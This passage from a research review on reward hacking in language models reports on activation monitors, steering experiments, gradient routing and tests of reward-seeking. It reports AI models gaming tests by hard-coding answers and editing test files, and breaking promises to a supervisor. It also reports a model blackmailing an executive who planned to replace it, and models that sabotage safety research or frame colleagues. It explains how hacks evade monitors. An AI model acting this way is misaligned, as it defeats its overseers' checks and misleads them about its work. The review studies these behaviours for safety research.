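The researchers report that accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in all of these conditions. But the problems that the model had always solved were more sensitive to the changes than the newly solved ones, the reverse of the pattern on leaked benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to differences between the two groups of problems.

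### Suppressing recall

Yan and colleagues also scaled the activity of ten neurons per layer that were linked to the correct answer. Scaling them in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the leaked benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points or raised it by 4.4, depending on the direction of scaling, but had no consistent effect on clean problems.

The researchers then built a more selective test. A probe at layer 19 scores each problem, and if the score is high enough, they halve the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. If this makes a correct answer wrong, the answer probably depended on the shortcut.

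| Problems | Flagged by the probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, newly solved | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

On MATH-500, 19 of the 79 flagged correct answers became wrong. The other 60 may have come from real problem-solving, or recall may have continued through other layers.

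The probe almost never flagged problems in the newer benchmarks, so the researchers almost never altered the neurons there. The unchanged scores therefore show that the probe rarely raises false alarms on those problems, but not that the neurons are irrelevant to honest reasoning. A better control would suppress the same neurons on clean problems regardless of the probe's output, and suppress 50 random neurons on the flagged ones.

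### Two answers to the same problem

Yan and colleagues also compared two runs with the same weights and prompt on one MATH-500 problem. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a rewarded sample with an ordinary one. The problem was to write −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 in the form a < x < b and find a + b. One run gave the correct answer, 4, and the other gave 3.

The researchers used the *logit lens*, which converts activations partway through the network into token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that layer. In the successful run, an early signal appeared at layer 19 and the MLP at layer 23 strongly promoted "4". In the failed run, the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 also promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered "3". The researchers conclude that the memory was present in both runs and that the strength of the trigger determined whether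 the model used it. If they are right, the rewarded run used the same circuit as the failed run, only more strongly.

The written solutions suggest a simpler explanation. The successful run found that x lies between −1 and 5, and added those limits to get 4. The failed run did not add 1 to the upper limit, so it added −1 and 4 and got 3. That error would produce the wrong answer without any failure of memory. The number 4 also appeared in the failed run as the uncorrected upper limit, which might be why some layers still promoted it.

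### One family of models

The evidence for this circuit comes almost entirely from Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on 38 newly solved problems from 39.5% to 2.6%, a much larger effect than in the 7B model. Qwen3-8B could complete leaked problems, and its later layers had changed in a similar way, but copying activations from the trained model didn't produce the same pattern of recovery. The researchers think Qwen3-8B relies less on leaked answers.

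Llama and OLMo showed no sign of the circuit, but also no sign of having memorised the problems. They are good controls for whether this kind of training creates recall without prior memorisation, which it apparently didn't. We can't use them to determine where recall would happen in a Llama model that had seen the answers. The result also might not apply to other shortcuts, such as exploiting a faulty test.

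### Predicting wrong steps from the shape of a graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked whether software could judge a reasoning step from its attribution graph without knowing what the features mean. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step the model wrote. They summarised each graph with measurements such as the number of active features, how strongly those features influenced the output and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these measurements to predict whether the step was correct.

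They tested it on logical expressions, arithmetic and the word problems in GSM8K. The table gives AUROC scores, with a column for each kind of problem used for training. The last column gives the best result from simpler methods, such as checking the model's confidence.

| Tested on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K | All three | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
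| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The classifier that used the graphs did better than the simpler methods when it had trained on the same kind of problem. Otherwise it usually did worse, and twice it did worse than guessing. Errors in logic and errors in word problems therefore leave different traces, and a detector trained on known failures could easily miss a new kind. Training on all three tasks helped, but that requires examples of each. Even the GSM8K classifier was far from practical, because it flagged 80% of correct steps when set to catch 95% of wrong ones.

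Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct a few mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. They traced the mistake to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they fixed an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

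These corrections fit the idea that a better output can come from the same computation working better, since changing the strength of one feature was enough to turn failure into success. The distribution of graphs also fits this idea, because wrong steps formed a dense group inside the range covered by correct ones. The researchers describe many of these wrong steps as near misses. However, some correct steps lay in a region that contained no wrong steps.

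The classifier separates correct steps from incorrect ones, which is a different task from separating the highest-reward outputs from ordinary ones. Correct steps made up 99.8% of the logic data, so they were the ordinary case. A step that recalls a leaked answer would also count as correct.

### How often does this happen among the best answers?

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are good evidence that a model can reach the same answer by computing it or by working backwards from a hint. None of these studies estimates how often the highest-reward answers have an unusual cause. Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts they expected to be revealing, and Mirtaheri and Belkin put a hint in every prompt they probed.

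The closest thing to a rate of recalled answers comes from Yan and colleagues, who disrupted the model's answers to 19 of 128 newly solved problems (15%). But those problems came from a benchmark chosen because it had probably leaked, and they excluded any that the model could already solve. The true share among the 128 could also be higher, because the probe missed some problems and the intervention may not have blocked recall completely.

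To estimate this directly, researchers would collect many answers to the same prompt, keep those with the highest reward, and trace the cause of each. If 1% of them had an unusual cause, researchers would need to trace about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Attribution graphs give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of prompts, so at that rate researchers would have to attempt about 1,200 traces to get 300 that worked. They would also have to choose which tokens to examine in each long solution.

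## Does reward hacking leave a distinct internal trace?

If reward hacking left a recognisable mark in a model's activations, researchers could look for that mark instead of tracing high-reward outputs one at a time. Several studies from 2026 report such marks, but they support different claims. Some show that a classifier can detect cheating from the activations, and others show that a feature affects how often the model cheats. A stronger claim is that cheating uses parts of the network that honest work doesn't need, which would mean that hacks have their own mechanism.

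An internal feature can predict and influence reward hacking even if no separate mechanism produces it. Suppose a feature that responds to repeated test failures makes a coding model more likely to cheat. A probe could use that feature to predict cheating, and steering it would change the cheating rate, even if the same circuits wrote both the honest and the dishonest code.

### Reading cheating from activations

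Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model alternative *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions, and a hack adapter on a dataset of answers that exploit the way they will be evaluated. The monitor has three steps:

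1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at each token as features, in each of the model's last four layers.
2. A linear classifier uses a compressed version of these features to estimate the probability that the activations came from the hack adapter.
3. The monitor averages the probabilities over the model's reasoning (or over its answer, if it writes no reasoning) and over the four layers. It reports a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

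Wilhelm and colleagues also trained adapters on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples, which the monitor had never seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. The table shows how well the monitor agreed with GPT-4o as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags).

| Hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
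|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The classifier scores well, but it may be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the cheating. It was trained to recognise which adapter produced an activation, without labels for individual answers, and the hack adapter changes the model's activations even when the model answers honestly. The classifier's average probability rose with the share of hacking data, but this would happen in either case.

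F1 scores can't rule this out, because a monitor that flags everything scores well when most answers are hacks. If 90% of an adapter's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.95. With 64% hacks, it would give 0.78, about what the monitor scored on Qwen's hack adapter. That was Qwen's lowest score, although the classifier had trained on that adapter. The score may be low because the monitor also flagged the adapter's occasional honest answers.

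The timing of the signal is ambiguous in the same way. In Llama, the monitor's probability was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon resembled Qwen when hacking examples made up 5% or 10% of the training data, but its signal was more even at higher proportions. Wilhelm and colleagues think an early signal reflects a broad change in the model's policy. But an adapter affects the activations from the first token, so a classifier that detected only the adapter could also produce an early signal.

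### Comparing hacks and refusals in one model

A better comparison keeps the weights the same. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 long transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on coding tasks, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. Another language model marked the passages, each about a sentence long, in which Qwen was hacking and those in which it explicitly declined to hack.

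For each run, the researchers subtracted the average activation of all other passages from that of the hacking passages, then averaged the differences over runs to get a hacking direction. They calculated a declining direction the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. Both kinds of passage tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, shortly before the model acts, and Meek and colleagues suggest that the shared part may reflect pressure to finish the task. A probe trained to separate hacks from ordinary reasoning could therefore mistake other decisions for hacks.

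To remove the shared part, they scaled both directions to the same length and subtracted one from the other. A method for translating directions into words linked the hacking end of the resulting direction to "trick" and "disguise", and the other end to "confirm" and "correct". This is better evidence of a hacking signal than the adapter comparison, because the same weights produced both kinds of passage. However, a sentence that plans to hard-code a test result also differs in content from one that accepts a failed test, so the direction may represent what the model is writing. In that case, someone could learn the same thing by reading the reasoning.

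*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) calculates directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated from everyday sentences unrelated to coding, using 80 pairs per concept. Each direction correctly classified all 20 held-out pairs. The models therefore represent these concepts when they read about them, but a model could still produce a hack without using any of them.

### Changing how often a model cheats

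In an experiment at Anthropic, features with no special connection to code strongly affected cheating. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, 1,200 for each. To get a "desperate" direction, they averaged the activations for the "desperate" stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed some variation unrelated to emotion. They made a "calm" direction in the same way. They don't claim that the model feels either emotion.

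They then gave the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, it had to add up 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in function can. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sum almost instantly. In one hack, the model's program checked only ten numbers for even spacing before applying the formula, so it would give wrong answers for many other lists.

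In an example transcript, activation along the desperate direction rose as the model's attempts failed, especially when it began to consider special treatment for the test lists. It fell once the hack passed. This is only a correlation, and an honest run with as many failures might show the same rise. Steering provides the causal evidence. Across seven impossible tasks, the hacking rates were approximately:

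| Direction | Steering away (−0.1) | Steering towards (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

The steering strengths are fractions of the typical size of the model's activations. On the list task, the model hacked in 30% of runs without steering. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" at half the strength in the table raised this to 100%, and steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" lowered it to 0%.

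The desperate direction looks more like an influence on which strategy the model chooses than a separate mechanism for cheating. Without steering, the model cheated in some runs and gave up honestly in others, so both strategies were already available. The direction is also active in situations unrelated to cheating, such as when a user describes losing their job and home. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the direction became active when the model detected that it was using up its token budget. High activation alone would therefore be weak evidence that an output is a hack.

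The desperate direction might still switch on a dedicated cheating circuit, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not trace how the direction affects the model's code. They also counted each run as either a hack or not, so the hacking rates can't show whether intermediate steering produces a mix of clearly honest and clearly dishonest runs or many borderline ones. Because the tasks were impossible, the results also don't show how steering affects the model's ability to solve a problem honestly.

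Meek and colleagues did check for lost ability. Qwen3.5-27B hacked 27% of their impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original versions. The researchers limited how far its activations could go along the hacking direction v, by replacing the activations h with

h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

This method changes activations only when the activation along v exceeds the threshold τ. It cut hacking to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of original tasks solved. Another direction, optimised to make honest statements more likely, cut hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original tasks.

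These results pass one of the tests for an internal choice, because steering changed the strategy without reducing the skill. But giving the model written principles against reward hacking produced almost the same reduction, to 2%. The principles didn't remove any part of the network, so the similar effect of steering is not evidence that steering disabled a cheating circuit.

A feature that only affects whether the model chooses an exploit or an honest attempt can still determine which kind makes up most of the highest-reward outputs. Suppose honest attempts pass 10% of the time and exploits always pass. If the exploit rate rises from 5% to 70%, exploits' share of passing outputs rises from 34% to 96%.

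The influence of such a feature may also be hard to see in the text. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards desperation on the list task, it cheated more often, but its written reasoning stayed composed. Steering it away from calm produced capitalised outbursts and open talk of cheating.

### Confining cheating to a removable part

Researchers can also train a model so that its cheating depends on parts they can later delete. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with a method called GRAFT. They add two equal groups of neurons to every MLP layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, and keep the original weights fixed. The model attempts each task with both adapters active, and a monitor checks for hacks. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget adapter. Otherwise it updates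 both. The researchers also train the retain adapter alone on a related task, usually one without exploits. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward for hacks that evade it. When developers penalise flagged attempts, training favours hacks that the monitor misses.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic game. For example, the model has to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once, and can answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns both its solution and the program that checks the solution, so it can cheat by making the checker accept everything. It can also delete the rule about using each number once, or change the numbers in the problem. The monitor caught only checkers that accepted everything.

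With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using the detectable hack but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, it used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, only 1.6% of its attempts were hacks of any kind, compared with 4.7% before this training. Its solve rate also rose by about 16 percentage points on a version of the game that made cheating impossible.

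Undetected hacks never became common in this experiment, even before the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from them because it already had a hack that worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that detected and undetected hacks depended on the same neurons.

Their toy tasks provide better evidence for that. In one, a small model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned a bonus for adding words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor didn't flag "indeed", so a model trained with a penalty learned to use that word. In some of the six tasks, GRAFT models kept using undetectable hacks throughout training, yet deleting the forget adapter suppressed those hacks too. The adapter had apparently learned something that both kinds of hack needed. But this depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. When the researchers swapped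 the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the final model still hacked about 60% of the time.

GRAFT also has drawbacks. It often led to worse performance on the intended task than a penalty did, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the forget adapter. If a model learns to cheat on every attempt, training has no honest attempts left to reinforce.

### Imposed separation and natural separation

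GRAFT shows that a model's cheating can depend on particular neurons, but the researchers created that dependence by choosing which neurons could learn from flagged hacks. A model that learned to cheat in ordinary training might use the same neurons for both honest and dishonest work.

In one control experiment, Ward and colleagues updated both adapters on every attempt. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so hacking had not spontaneously collected in that adapter. This isn't evidence against natural separation, because each adapter might have contained its own hacking circuit.

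Even with GRAFT, the forget adapter is not the only source of cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate transcripts of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The original model cheated on about 30% of them, but the GRAFT model never cheated after the researchers deleted its forget adapter. The original weights hadn't changed, so deleting the forget adapter can't fully explain the drop to zero. The retain adapter must have made the model less likely to cheat. The researchers trained only one model with each method, so the exact rates are uncertain.

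Weight changes during ordinary training provide some indirect evidence. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight changes at two checkpoints. The similarity was around 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run that learned to hack. This suggests that learning to hack changed the course of training, though learning any new strategy midway might do the same. The difference appeared in nearly every type of component in the network, which gives no sign of a small, separate cheating circuit. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, the signals that determine weight changes, to detect hacks.

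### Does hacking draw on a broader trait?

An internal trace of cheating could belong to one particular trick, a general readiness to cheat, or an even broader trait such as dishonesty. Ward and colleagues looked for a general readiness to cheat by taking the Qwen3-8B model from the arithmetic game and testing it on two sets of programming problems:

| Model | Hacks on HumanEval | Hacks on LeetCode |
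|---|---|---|
| Before training on the game | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| After training, with both adapters | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| After training, with the forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model mostly hard-coded the expected answers. This was impossible in the arithmetic game, so the forget adapter had learned more than one way to cheat. But the LeetCode prompts closely resembled those of the game, and in four of five versions that differed more, the hacking rate stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's. The adapter might contain a limited readiness to cheat, a habit tied to the task's format, or a form of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking directly.

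Steering experiments suggest that the internal directions that affect cheating also affect other misbehaviour. When Meek and colleagues steered their model towards hacking while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often. Steering the other way had a smaller effect. In Anthropic's study, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It used blackmail in 72% of runs when the researchers steered it towards desperation and in none when they steered it away.

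Training a model to hack can also change how it behaves elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack coding tasks in that study went on to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broader misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

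The spread from hacking to broader misalignment depended on how the training prompt described hacking. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern with Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests. They combined several measures of misbehaviour into one score, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Hackers from five training runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated hackers scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

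Two models can therefore learn to exploit the same tests and still behave differently elsewhere. This suggests that misbehaviour spreads because of what the model associates with hacking, not because of the exploit itself. But Jose and Stastny measured only behaviour, and an inoculated model may instead learn the wider misbehaviour and tie it to the training prompt, so that it doesn't appear when the prompt is absent.

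Another of their experiments supports the idea that associations play a role. Before training Llama to hack, they fine-tuned it on documents that linked hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. The model gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone.

Existing associations were harder to undo. The researchers fine-tuned other copies on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. These models gave favourable answers about hacking even when challenged, but after learning to hack they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, worse than models not trained on the documents. A model's answers about hacking are therefore a poor guide to what else it will learn when it learns to hack.

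Reward hacking also leads to wider misbehaviour much less consistently in some open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the available hacks, all the models learned to use them under most training settings, but wider misbehaviour varied widely. It barely increased in the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which had learned about the hacks from documents, framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests.

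Their inoculation results also differed from Anthropic's. A prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour. In a later discussion, Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret.

A monitor for signs of a broadly misaligned character might therefore work on one model but miss most hacks in another. It would be especially likely to miss hacks by inoculated models, which can reward hack as often as other reward-hacking models while showing little sign of misalignment elsewhere.

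## Is the model pursuing the task or the grader?

A coding model might learn to reward hack out of habit, marking difficult tests as skipped on every task without using any information about the grader. A *reward-seeking* model instead chooses its behaviour based on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A belief here is any information the model acts on as if it were true, even if the model never mentions it. A reward-seeking model may never hack, since honest work is often the surest way to earn reward.

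*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing such beliefs and measuring whether behaviour changed accordingly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the study.

### Why high reward cannot separate the two

Suppose a developer wants a working bug fix, and the tests accept only working fixes. A model that tries to fix the bug and a model that tries to pass the tests will both submit working fixes and earn full reward, so training penalises neither. Adding more tasks like this won't separate the two models, because they behave differently only where the grader's score doesn't match what the developer wants.

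When the grader and the developer disagree, training favours the model that follows the grader. Suppose they disagree on 2% of tasks, where following the grader earns 1 and following the developer earns 0, and both strategies average 0.7 on the rest. Their overall averages are 0.706 and 0.686. If one policy contained both strategies, nearly all the weight would eventually shift to following the grader under the replicator equation, even though the two look the same on 98% of tasks.

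Researchers could write a prompt in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was still seeking reward despite its apparent loyalty to users.

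A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show when it is pursuing the grader. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the model. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treat an invented fact as true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict the text. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe what a grader or another party prefers, but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model might then imitate the behaviour.

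Many of the invented facts are implausible, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of Python loop. A model would probably doubt such a claim if it appeared in a prompt. After fine-tuning, the model can recall the claim as background knowledge, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a test.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work, because a model could infer others from it. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. A model that learns only what the grader likes could similarly infer that users like it too.

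One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each writes comprehensions. They repeat this with single versus double quotation marks and with two styles of error handling. None of these choices affects whether a program is correct.

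Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs with feature f when the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers the alternative, and R(G_¬f, D_f) the share when they have swapped preferences. The measure is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 1% to 9% counts as 2.3, for example, while a rise from 50% to 58% counts as only 0.3. The researchers also smooth the rates slightly so that a rate of exactly 0% or 100% doesn't give an infinite value.

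The result compares how much two parties influence the model, so a gap of zero could mean that neither influences it or that both influence it equally.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gap slightly favoured the grader for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. The gap had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method detected the change even where it identified the wrong party.

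### Keeping or breaking a promise

The same method can test choices that matter more than quotation marks. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

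The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, for an early and a late checkpoint of the same o3 training run. The last column converts the difference to log-odds.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that pursued the task regardless of what anyone wanted would break its promise under both beliefs about the grader. But the late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished. Obedience to the developer can't explain this, because it would have produced the opposite pattern.

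The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did with documents saying that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the copy given documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. This may be because the checkpoint already expected reward for passing tests, so the documents about finishing added little new information.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, and then that the grader would run unit tests. The checkpoint went on to make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. The documents described situations much like the promise task, which may have made the beliefs unusually easy to apply. But the effect also appeared in a task about falsifying regulatory reports,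 where the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### More reward training, larger gaps

For the coding styles, the researchers tested four checkpoints from the o3 run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap between the grader and each other party grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed on a set of programming exercises and a set involving moral dilemmas.

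The growth might occur only because later checkpoints are better at absorbing documents. The small changes in the other gaps are only weak evidence against this, because better absorption would enlarge an existing preference for the grader but have little effect on a gap near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth, though all four checkpoints come from one training run.

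They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with RLVR on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Grader against users | Average over all three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 29 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reward hacker | 83 | 86 |
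| Kimi K2.5, original | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, reward hacker | 7 | 15 |

A narrow habit of editing test files should not change how a model writes lists. The documents never mentioned the list exploit, so the large increase in gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned something more general about satisfying graders. The much smaller increase in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood's impression that this model picked up reward hacking less strongly. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

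### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for the AI safety course ARENA 9.0, tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3 and did not find the increase in reward-seeking. Ai2, the research institute that developed Olmo 3, has published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so vigji could fine-tune both on documents about conflicting preferences and compare them.

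The method may have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor set-up. Even their own models sometimes recalled an invented fact when asked directly but didn't use it in a coding task. Training Olmo 3 to please the grader and checking that the gap grows would be a useful control. If the gap didn't grow, the null result would be weak evidence about RLVR.

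Olmo 3 may also have received too little reward training, or training of a different kind. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, that received another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that someone might be evaluating it. This increase shows that longer training can still change related behaviour in Olmo, although a model can notice an evaluation without trying to please the grader.

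What the training rewarded could matter more than how long it lasted. If Olmo's graders rarely rewarded anything its developers didn't want, following the grader would have given a model little advantage. Olmo models can learn worse behaviour, since Golechha and colleagues trained one to hack. Model families also differ in how far they generalise. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack generalises across coding problems much more readily in gpt-oss models than in Qwen 3 models.

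The null result makes it less likely that RLVR produces reward-seeking in every model. It is weaker evidence against the o3 result, because that result came from a different model and training run.

### From beliefs to circuits

The experiments on o3 are good evidence that beliefs about the grader influence what the model does. They don't show which parts of the network represent those beliefs or turn them into a decision. Fine-tuning could also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not check for this by broadly comparing the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts.

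Several motives would produce the same gap. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes models that want to be deployed, regardless of reward. If such a model believed that pleasing the grader led to deployment, it would behave like a reward-seeker in these tests.

Højmark and colleagues summarise some evidence from the internals of Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's activations that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some of the reward therefore seems to have depended on that representation, but steering can also lower reward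 by damaging useful skills.

The quotation-mark experiment would be a good place to start looking for the circuit, because the choice is usually a single token. Researchers could give both copies the same prompt and partial program, stopping just before a quotation mark. They would then patch activations from the copy whose grader scores single quotes higher into the other copy, one layer at a time, and measure how much of the log-odds gap each patch transfers. A late layer might carry only the instruction to write a single quote. If the same earlier components also affected which loops the model writes and whether it breaks a promise, they would be better candidates for a general mechanism that follows the grader.

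Even that wouldn't establish that the highest-reward outputs have a different cause. A model could use its beliefs about the grader on every attempt and still fail most of them because it lacks the skill. Successful and failed attempts would then depend equally on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not sort outputs by reward, so their data can't rule this out.

To find out, researchers could take many attempts at one task from the original model, with a graded reward, and return to the midpoint of each. From there they would generate new endings, some with the grader representation suppressed and some without. They need the endings without suppression for comparison because the best attempts scored well partly by luck and would usually do worse on a second try. Suppose the top programs originally averaged 95 points, and their new endings average 80 without suppression and 60 with it.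 Only the 20-point drop from 80 to 60 could be due to suppression. If suppression lowered the scores of middling programs by just 2 points, the top programs would depend more heavily on the grader representation. If it lowered those scores by 20 points too, reward-seeking would be part of how the model ordinarily works.

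## Can different mechanisms be told apart in principle?

Suppressing the grader representation is a useful experiment only if researchers already suspect that the grader matters. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposal for finding unusual causes without such a suspicion. Researchers would explain why a model succeeds on examples they trust, then flag any later success that this explanation doesn't cover. Paul Christiano proposed this in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

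### A diamond and some cameras

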